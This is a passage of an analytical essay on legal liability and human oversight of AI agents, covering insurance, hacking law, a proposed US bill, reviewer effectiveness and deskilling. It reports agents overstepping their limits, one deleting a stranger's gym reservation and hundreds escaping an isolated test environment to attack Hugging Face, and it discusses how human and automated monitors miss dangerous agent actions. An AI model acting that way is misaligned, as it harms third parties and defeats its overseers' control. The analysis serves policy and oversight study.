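The terms can still determine who pays in the end. If the landlord promised to indemnify the vendor (reimburse it for claims by outsiders), the vendor pays the tenant and then collects from the landlord. The tenant is no worse off as long as both companies are solvent, but the vendor has lost its reason to add the follow-up question. Lawmakers who put liability on vendors to make agents safer therefore have to decide how far vendors may pass it on. The bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* appears to address this problem, since it devotes a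 title to "unconscionable liability limitations".

### When the responsible party cannot pay

A company that can't pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. Imagine a small vendor with €50,000 in assets whose agent has a 1% chance each year of causing €1 million of damage. The expected damage is

0.01 × €1,000,000 = €10,000 a year,

but the vendor can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is

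0.01 × €50,000 = €500 a year.

It would not spend €2,000 a year on a precaution that removed the risk, even though that would be worth €10,000 a year to everyone combined. The same reasoning applies to the woman who rents out four flats.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, and most countries already require it of drivers. An insurer liable for the €1 million would charge the vendor at least €10,000 a year without the precaution and much less with it, so the vendor would take the precaution. But requiring insurance works only if insurers offer the cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. A deployer whose insurer adopted such a clause could discover only after the flood that it was not covered.

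Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on a discussion in Congress in October 2026 about compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Since 1957, that act has combined private insurance with a legal limit on liability. Each plant's operator now buys about $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors pay into a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that amount, and Congress has to decide what to do about any further damage.

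The few leading AI laboratories could contribute to a fund of this kind, which would give each a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety. The panellists thought the risk would be hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share weaknesses. Shared weaknesses also threaten the fund. After an accident at one reactor, the operators of the others can usually still pay, but a flaw common to several models could harm every contributor's customers in the same week.

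The limit on liability is another problem because it leaves victims or taxpayers to bear the worst losses. A catastrophe fund would not help a tenant with €800 of wet furniture. Ordinary landlord liability insurance that does not exclude AI would help her far more.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

So far, the landlord's agent has done its assigned job badly. Responsibility is harder to divide when an agent does something nobody assigned it.

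IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* describes a small example from Australia. A man called Andrew was experimenting with OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that he ran on Anthropic's Claude. He was fourth on the waiting list for a fitness class and asked the agent whether he could move up. It removed the person at the front of the list, gave Andrew the place, and then told him it couldn't reverse the change.

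The person who lost the place seems never to have learned why, and hardly anyone answered for it. Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class* reports that Anthropic declined to comment and that the booking software company said it doesn't discuss specific security matters. Andrew, who was both deployer and user, did have the agent report the flaw to the software company. IBTimes UK stresses that the weakness was in the booking software, not in the AI. The software company therefore has a flaw to fix, but that flaw doesn't excuse the removal.

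Andrew had some reason to foresee that the agent would ignore limits, because when he had earlier asked for a different class, it reported booking him in months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Without that experience, someone who asks a question about a waiting list would not normally expect a stranger to lose her place. The easiest precaution would probably have been a setting that required his approval before the agent changed anything belonging to someone else. The agent's developers could have made that the default for everyone, which is an argument for giving them part of the responsibility even though they charged nothing.

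The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was far larger, and the developer was also the deployer. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, recounts that on 21 July OpenAI attributed the attack to its own agents, which had left a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI acknowledges that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, but Soham Mehta, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, told the October panel that Hugging Face had repelled the attack.

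OpenAI had no customer to blame, so the usual argument about who configured what doesn't arise. Hugging Face also hadn't agreed to any terms that made it "solely responsible" for anything. In this respect, the case is easier than the landlord's. But the EU directive's strict liability would not cover this incident, the best-known of the year, because companies can't claim under the directive.

OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so it could hardly claim that it didn't know they could. Its use of an isolated environment suggests it also foresaw that they might reach something outside the test. The remaining question is whether its precautions were good enough. Keith reports doubts about how well OpenAI isolated the environment and monitored the agents, and about whether it acted quickly enough after discovering what they were doing.

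Earlier, in May 2026, someone attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI has said it is investigating. If the researchers are right and OpenAI knew or should have known at the time, the July attack was a repetition. According to The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who’s to blame?*, OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" in its August post-mortem. After a public warning like that, any large developer will struggle to call the next such attack unforeseeable.

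OpenAI has answered to more people than anyone did over the gym booking. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI published a technical report, slowed its development work, held back a model and notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued the company under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asking a court to stop it from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents. Hawley opened his own investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*.

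Some harms from such incidents are difficult to compensate. Dickinson Wright also mentions agents that targeted an Australian government website containing health information. If an agent read a patient's records, she may have lost no money and suffered no injury, so neither product liability nor an ordinary negligence claim fits her loss well. She would probably have to rely on privacy law, which can require the site's operator to tell her what happened.

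### Does a crime need a human's intent?

Most hacking laws punish people who meant to break in, or who at least knew they had no permission. IBTimes UK identifies three Australian federal offences that cover conduct like the gym booking, and all three require proof that the person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. Andrew had asked about a place in a class, and no charges have been reported.

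The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, has a similar intent requirement. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that lawmakers had written this requirement for human offenders and that it could limit the use of such laws against companies (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). The act also covers damage caused recklessly, but only if the person who caused it first accessed a computer intentionally and without authorisation.

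What the person behind the agent knew therefore matters a great deal. Under a law that requires intent or knowledge, the likely results are:

| What the deployer did | State of mind | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to break into a rival's system | Intent | Guilty, because the agent was only her tool |
| Saw the agent breaking in and let it continue | Knowledge | Probably guilty |
| Knew it had broken into systems before and gave it the same freedom again | Recklessness | Probably not guilty |
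| Never considered the danger | At most negligence | Not guilty |

Prosecuting the deployer who told her agent to break in requires no new law. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, reports that a presidential order of June 2026 already directs the Department of Justice to prioritize cases against people who use agents for nefarious purposes. The deployer who ignored earlier break-ins is a harder case. She took a serious risk with other people's systems, but a law based on intent treats her much like someone who had never heard of the danger.

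Legislatures often make recklessness enough for a crime. They can even drop the mental element, as many countries do for selling contaminated food, though usually for offences with modest penalties. Presuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law would be a mistake, as participants in the October panel warned. It would punish a company for what its software did without asking whether anyone there had done wrong.

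### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill to close part of this gap. According to Hawley's news release, which Targeted News Service carried, the bill is meant to hold the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. "Operators" are roughly what other literature on this subject calls deployers.

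MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill with separate liability tests for operators and developers. An operator would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

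The operator's test is odd, at least in this description, because the agent is the one acting "recklessly". Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, and it is unclear what that would mean for software. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an article in which Hawley put the test differently, making users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". This version is much better because it requires the deployer to be reckless. Nearly every deployer knowingly runs its agent, so without that requirement a careful company could face prosecution for an accident.

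For large developers, the case would depend mostly on the safeguards, because they test their models for hacking ability and could rarely deny having reason to know about it. In the Hugging Face case, a court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have relied on the same isolation and monitoring, which is close to the question in a negligence claim. But the bill carries criminal penalties, and Murphy says that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". Prison seems too harsh for an executive who merely should have known about a danger, though it is easier to defend for one who knew and overruled the engineers who wanted better safeguards.

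Most Republicans at the September hearing had a different objection. Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasised the need to keep up with China, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation. He favours voluntary commitments like those AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September, which he called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Competition with China may be a reason to avoid slow licensing procedures, but it is a weaker reason to leave Hugging Face to pay for damage OpenAI's agents did, since somebody in the United States bears that cost either way.

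OpenAI told Roll Call that it looked forward to working with Hawley on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", a statement that commits it to very little on liability.

The bill is also narrow. It covers hacking, so it would do nothing for a tenant whose leak an agent ranked as routine. It also might not get money to the victims of small intrusions. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already lets victims sue, but generally only if they have lost at least $5,000, and a missed gym class is worth perhaps $20. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested going further. He floated a right for consumers to sue developers and deployers after an AI agent's cyberattack, along with strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths connected to such an attack. Limiting strict liability to the gravest harms would avoid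 most of the difficulties of applying it to every misjudged repair.

On 2 October, LaCasse still described the senators as planning to introduce the bill. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright wrote about what would happen "if it passes". Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act is a separate bill. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Warner introduced it on the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the breach.

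### Agents that refuse to break the law

In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars proposed "law-following AI", in which developers would build agents to refuse illegal actions, even when a user orders them and even when breaking the law would be the easiest way to finish a task. The agent would have legal duties, but it would not need to have rights or own property.

In the gym case, Andrew gave no unlawful order, so an agent that refused only unlawful orders would still have removed the stranger from the list. To avoid this, it would also have had to check whether its own way of carrying out a lawful request was legal, as a human assistant would do without thinking.

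However, the law is often unclear. In the dispute over Perplexity's shopping agent, the appeal was still pending months after the first ruling. An agent would have to proceed despite some legal doubts to be useful, but it would offer little protection if it went ahead whenever it found a plausible argument for doing so. Developers would also have to show that trained agents still refuse when a task is hard, since OpenAI itself attributes the Hugging Face breach to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

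Even a perfectly law-abiding agent could rank a drip too low, because a bad ranking breaks no law that the agent could have checked beforehand. But law-following agents would make some cases against deployers easier to prove. If agents normally refused to enter other people's systems, a deployer who switched that refusal off would struggle to claim that the break-in was a surprise.

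## What effective oversight requires, and how much one person can do

Many of the precautions discussed so far, such as having staff read every message that mentions water, work only if the reviewer notices the agent's mistake. Reviewers often miss mistakes that are right on their screens. How many they catch depends on what they can see, how tired they are, what happens when they object, and how many decisions they must make in a day.

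### Approving, watching and auditing

People use "human oversight" to describe at least three jobs. An approver reviews each step and must approve it before it takes effect. A watcher lets the agent go ahead but can stop it. An auditor examines finished work, usually a sample, to find out what went wrong and how to prevent it next time.

If the landlord has someone approve all 1,000 rankings, that person can correct a badly ranked leak before it does any damage, but every tenant has to wait for her, including the one whose ceiling is about to collapse. A watcher causes no such delay and often has time to act, since a leak that the agent ranks as routine at nine in the evening may not bring the ceiling down until morning. She couldn't step in quickly enough if the agent completed trades in milliseconds. An audit a month later is too late to prevent damage, but an auditor who reads 200 old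 cases together may discover that the agent underrates drips, which is hard to see when handling requests one at a time. The pattern of discounts in Anthropic's vending machine trial was also hard to see from individual requests.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) recommend combining several layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs, people in the systemic layer look for patterns over days or weeks and redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a person present has no value by itself. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents interact. In that case, oversight has to rely more on limits set before deployment.

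### The reviewer who clicks "approve"

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. Suppose a reviewer at the landlord sees one request after another, each with the agent's ranking and an "approve" button. She could fail any of the four:

| Condition | What it requires | How the reviewer could fail it |
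|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does or what follows from it | Her "reject" button sends the request to a queue that nobody reads until Monday |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise the risk and what would reduce it | She sees the agent's summary, "minor drip", but not the tenant's words about water in the light fitting |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her mind on the job | After four hours of correct rankings, her attention drifts |
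| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | Her bonus depends on how many requests she clears |

In each case she clicks "approve", and the log records an approval that looks just like a careful one.

An overseer's good intentions are easy to undermine. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may stop overriding it if she can't easily explain her doubts. They also warn against giving the job to someone who needs the system's results for other work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that people who use agents are normally in this position, because they want the task finished but are also the ones who are supposed to interrupt it.

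According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. So if a reviewer has fitting intentions but still can't oversee the agent effectively, she lacks at least one of those three and isn't responsible for the mistakes she lets through.

The four conditions don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave this open on purpose, because the overseer of a factory robot needs a stop button, while an overseer of university admissions may need only the power to disregard the system's advice. But a landlord can't use the conditions to decide whether catching 60% of the errors is acceptable.

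Gaube and colleagues make the scheme more practical by dividing knowledge into three parts. The relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. Each failure needs a different repair. If the tenant's own words are missing from the screen, the vendor should add them. If they are there in small print under a large green "Routine", someone should change the layout. If the reviewer reads "light fitting" and doesn't realise that water there is dangerous, she needs training. Gaube and colleagues add that to intervene, the overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible. It may not be if a reviewer recognises an emergency at two in the morning but has no plumber to send.

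Reviewers might also do better if they form their own opinion first. People who have already seen a system's answer tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. The landlord could therefore show the reviewer only the tenant's message, and reveal the agent's ranking after she has chosen her own. Sterz and colleagues report that forcing people to think first seems to reduce this effect somewhat, although people like such systems less. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction at important moments, and deployers to rotate overseers and train them to recognise fatigue. These measures take time, so a careful reviewer will get through fewer requests.

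### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains similar requirements, but only for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and the courts. Article 14 tells providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
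- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. So if the landlord used a high-risk system, the vendor would have to build a working "reject" button, and the landlord would have to assign someone to use it who knows about leaks and has the authority to overrule the agent.

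Sterz and colleagues find that these duties cover causal power, epistemic access and self-control fairly well, though the list combines a specific requirement for a stop button with vague ones about understanding. The articles barely address the overseer's intentions, so a reviewer could meet every item on the list and still review poorly because she earns a bonus for speed. Sterz and colleagues also criticise the list for leaving out the system's input. That would matter to the landlord, because a reviewer who never sees what the tenant wrote can interpret the output "routine" correctly and still miss the leak.

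Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

A repairs agent probably isn't high-risk, so neither article would require the landlord to employ a reviewer even after those dates. An agent that sorted applicants for a caretaker's job would normally be high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to agents, because people deploy agents to work largely on their own.

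### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects to such rules in general. As Sterz and colleagues report, he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found little evidence that people can provide the oversight the policies require. If they can't, requiring it may do harm, because an organisation can adopt a flawed system and point to the reviewer as the safeguard. Green would require evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it. Many of these policies also make staff responsible for catching a system's mistakes, even though organisations often buy the system because they expect it to make better decisions than those staff.

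Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. They cite a study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues of staff who screened child welfare calls in an American county. A fault had corrupted some of the risk scores the staff saw, and they were less likely to follow the wrong scores. Other research has found that people and machines can do better together when the machine narrows the options and passes the choice to a person only if more than one remains. Sterz and colleagues conclude that it would be a mistake to give up on oversight before working out when it is effective.

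This reply shows that oversight can work, but not that it works wherever a law requires it. Gaube and colleagues, who favour oversight, concede that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control and turns overseers into scapegoats. Green's demand for evidence therefore seems right, and a deployer could meet it fairly cheaply. The landlord could slip five old requests whose rankings are known to be wrong into each reviewer's daily pile. After 20 working days, it would know how many of the 100 planted errors each reviewer had caught. Airports already test baggage screeners in much the same way, by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays.

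### What one reviewer can do for the landlord

Having staff read all 1,000 requests costs the landlord €1,875 a day and averts €3,200 of damage if they catch 80% of the agent's errors. But each reviewer, who reads 160 requests a day at 3 minutes each, meets only one error in every 200, and after a few weeks of approving correct rankings she may hardly read them. If habit cuts the catch rate to 20%, full review averts only

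5 × 20% × €800 = €800 a day,

which is €1,075 less than it costs, because 20% is well below the break-even rate of about 47%.

Now suppose the landlord employs one reviewer, for €300 a day, and sends her the 160 riskiest requests. If these contain 60% of the errors, she sees three of the five. At the 80% rate she averts

3 × 80% × €800 = €1,920 a day.

(This is less generous than the earlier assumption that someone reading the messages about water would catch three errors a day, because this reviewer misses one in five.) The choice of requests matters as much as the reviewer's care:

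| Who reads what | Cost a day | Damage averted at 80% | Damage averted at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 reviewers read everything | €1,875 | €3,200 | €800 |
| One reviewer reads 160 at random | €300 | €512 | €128 |
| One reviewer reads the 160 riskiest | €300 | €1,920 | €480 |

The reviewer who reads the riskiest requests is worth her wages if she catches more than 12.5% of the errors in them. Hiring others to read the remaining 840 requests would cost another €1,575 a day. Those requests contain two errors, so even reviewers who caught both would prevent only €1,600 of damage. The landlord would do better to spend some of that money on giving the first reviewer more time for each request or on hiring a second plumber for night calls.

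All this depends on picking the right 160 requests. The costly errors are urgent leaks that the agent ranks as routine, so picking only the requests it ranks as most urgent would miss them. The landlord needs signs of risk that don't come from the ranking, such as any mention of water or gas, a second message from the same tenant, or an earlier leak in the same building. The landlord can find these signs by comparing old damage claims with the messages that preceded them.

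If the landlord picks badly, the result can be worse than no selection at all, because nobody looks at the other 840 requests and everyone believes that the dangerous ones are being checked. Sterz and colleagues list preselection among the things that can help an overseer, but the person who designs the selection then makes a bigger decision than any reviewer.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

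The 20% in this example may look pessimistic. The best available comparison comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask users for permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. At the landlord, 99.5% of the rankings are right, so a perfect reviewer would approve that many. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, somebody has to show them requests they should refuse.

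Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated classifier that reviews each action before the agent takes it blocked 89% of the same commands.

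If the landlord's reviewers did as badly as these testers, reading all 1,000 requests would prevent about €544 of damage a day and cost €1,875 in wages. One reviewer who read only the 160 riskiest would prevent about €326 of damage, barely more than her €300 wage. She would also reach her fiftieth request after two and a half hours.

These figures probably exaggerate how badly people do when they have something to lose. The testers were hired to work in a sandbox rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about a deleted folder than its owner would. The landlord's reviewer would also spend 3 minutes on each request, while a programmer in the middle of other work may take a second or two. Anthropic also has a stake in the result, because it sells the agent and fewer interruptions make it more useful. The company doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked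 in the experiment. Still, the testers' lack of interest alone can't easily explain a gap between 13.6% and 89%.

Real users also avoid permission requests when they can. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and that 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Mitchell and colleagues call the underlying problem approval fatigue. They add that even a user who wants to check properly faces long reasoning traces, tool calls and changes of plan, which agents generate faster than anyone can read.

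The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that reviewing plans is a better use of people's attention. Users review a plan once, at a natural pause, and decide something they care about, which is whether the plan is what they wanted. But they may reject it because they have changed their minds, so the rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that experienced programmers tend to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, which it may not be.

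### A company whose output outgrew its reviewers

Many software companies require a colleague to review each pull request, a proposed change to the code, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this practice at a mid-sized company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

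The company reached its target after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

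The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. About 11 of the 100 went through without human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, nine times as many. The same figures imply that the number of pull requests with written comments also rose, by about two thirds. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many without comment.

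He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results may mean that much of the old review was unnecessary, but the measures are coarse, cover a short period, and miss security holes, outages and code that nobody will understand in two years. Because the company was unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending, He and colleagues treat the gain in output as an upper bound on what others should expect.

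Reviewing AI-written code doesn't seem to be quicker either. At this company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, after allowing for their size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At this company, He and colleagues found no extra rounds, so the delay may come from reviewers taking longer to reply.

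Evidence from open-source software is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappears when the analysis weights contributors suitably, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat it. For "fleet operators", who appear to automate the most, the rate of human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI were closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members, which is the opposite of what one would expect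 if reviewers were rationing their attention sensibly.

### Can AI reviewers fill the gap?

Anthropic's experiment suggests that for some tasks an automated check can replace a person's approval of each step. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Of the 116 it allowed, the human testers caught only 6, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89% to 89.6%. A person who approves every step adds very little to a good automated check, at least if she pays as little attention as these testers did. Anthropic made the check the default for many of its customers in August 2026, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

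The results from He and colleagues are weaker evidence for AI reviewers. Automated review spread through the company without an obvious rise in faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many faults the AI reviewers caught.

An AI reviewer is less useful when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If the landlord adds one that catches 89% of errors, Anthropic's figure for a quite different task, and its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, 0.55 errors a day remain and the expected daily damage falls from €4,000 to €440. If the reviewer instead runs on the same model as the agent and also reads "drip" as minor, it misses all three of the daily errors about water and catches 89% of the other two, which leaves 3.22 errors and €2,576 of expected damage a day. Products from different vendors often share a model, so a deployer can't assume they will make different mistakes.

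This also limits the popular practice of saving human effort by sending people only the cases where two AI systems disagree. When both systems share a blind spot, they agree, and the request never reaches a person. The landlord could have someone read a random sample of the remaining requests, but this finds errors slowly. If the 840 requests outside the riskiest 160 contain two errors a day, a person who spends an hour a day reading 20 of them will find an error about once every three weeks. Planting errors would show much sooner whether the AI reviewer judges drips correctly.

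People therefore contribute more by deciding what the agent should aim for, what it may do without asking, and which mistakes matter most. They should also make the few irreversible decisions themselves, with enough time to consider them properly. Someone also has to test the AI reviewer and have the authority to switch the agent off when it fails. For the landlord, the easiest warning to get may be the damage claims that tenants already send, if one person reads them together and compares them with the agent's ranking of the original requests.

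## How relying on agents weakens the people who oversee them

A reviewer who catches 80% of an AI agent's errors in her first month may catch far fewer after a year, even if her tools, hours and pay stay the same. The more reliable the agent is, the less she practises the judgement she needs to check it, a problem engineers met decades before anyone deployed AI agents.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automation weakens the people who oversee it in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automated what they could and left people to watch the machine, take over when it failed, and do whatever nobody knew how to automate. Taking over needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but the person who takes over has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand every day. They may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes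 from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skill. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields that depend on technology and found that the ironies remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable.

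The woman who checks the landlord's repairs agent still belongs to that first generation of overseers. She ranked requests herself for ten years, so she knows what a tenant means by "a bit of water near the light". Her successor will have seen thousands of the agent's rankings but will have no experience of ranking requests.

### Four problems that people call deskilling

| What goes wrong | At the landlord | How long it takes |
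|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: accepting a machine's output even when it is wrong | The reviewer reads about water near the light, sees "routine" and approves | It can happen on the first day |
| Loss of awareness: not knowing what the system is doing | The agent fails at noon and nobody knows which leaks are still waiting for a plumber | A few hours away from the work |
| Deskilling: losing a skill because a machine now does the work | A clerk who used to rank leaks well has become slow and unsure | Probably months or years |
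| Never acquiring the skill | A new clerk has only ever approved rankings | The whole of her training |

These problems need different remedies. A good handover note shows the reviewer which leaks are open, but a new clerk won't learn from it how to recognise a dangerous one. Loss of awareness is mostly a problem with agents, because someone who carries out each step herself knows what she has done. The other three problems also arise with assistants that only give advice, and most of the research on them has studied such assistants.

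### Accepting wrong answers

The closest measurement of automation bias with agents is Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, in which few testers refused the commands. The test can't separate bias from inattention, because a tester who never reads the command isn't preferring the agent's judgement to her own. The landlord would need to know which it is, because larger print might help a reviewer who skims but wouldn't help one who reads the tenant's words and still defers to the agent.

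Mitchell and colleagues collect research on why people defer to agents. Users take fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer is accurate, and experienced developers assume code is right if it passes its tests. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this deference, especially when people work just outside their own field, such as when a good programmer uses an agent to write code in a language she doesn't know.

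Differences in rank may also weaken oversight. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in experience can stop a junior person from speaking up, and apply it to agents that are reluctant to challenge their instructions. It seems at least as likely that a new clerk will hesitate to overrule an agent that has been right 199 times out of 200.

### Losing track of the work

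Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine doesn't have time to do this.

Gaube and colleagues list three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, in increasing order of difficulty: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair does better than either alone. They acknowledge that taking over requires awareness of the situation, which may make it the hardest of the three when an agent works through a long queue on its own. Suppose the landlord's agent stops at noon with 300 requests open. If a clerk needs one minute to read each request and see what the agent has already done, she will finish reviewing them at five o'clock. A clerk who had been ranking the requests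 herself all morning would already know about the worst ones.

Bainbridge points out that an automated system can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it. The landlord's agent might send a plumber to eleven small leaks in one building over a month and close every request on time. A clerk handling the requests herself would probably have noticed by the fourth leak that the main pipe was failing.

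There is less evidence on how much damage this does with AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers who oversee coding agents become "cognitively distant" from the code and find even simple problems hard to fix, but that research doesn't measure how many more faults they miss.

### Do skilled people lose their skill?

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The tool assists the doctor by marking possible growths on the screen, but the doctor still does the examination.

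After the tool arrived, whether a colonoscopy used it depended on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some without it. The study compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

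A fall of six points would matter to patients, but the comparison has weaknesses. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or never use it, so something else may have changed between autumn and winter. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but other differences could have contributed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) called their study hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

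Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, then tested the idea in Norway. Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

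| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After statistical adjustment, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

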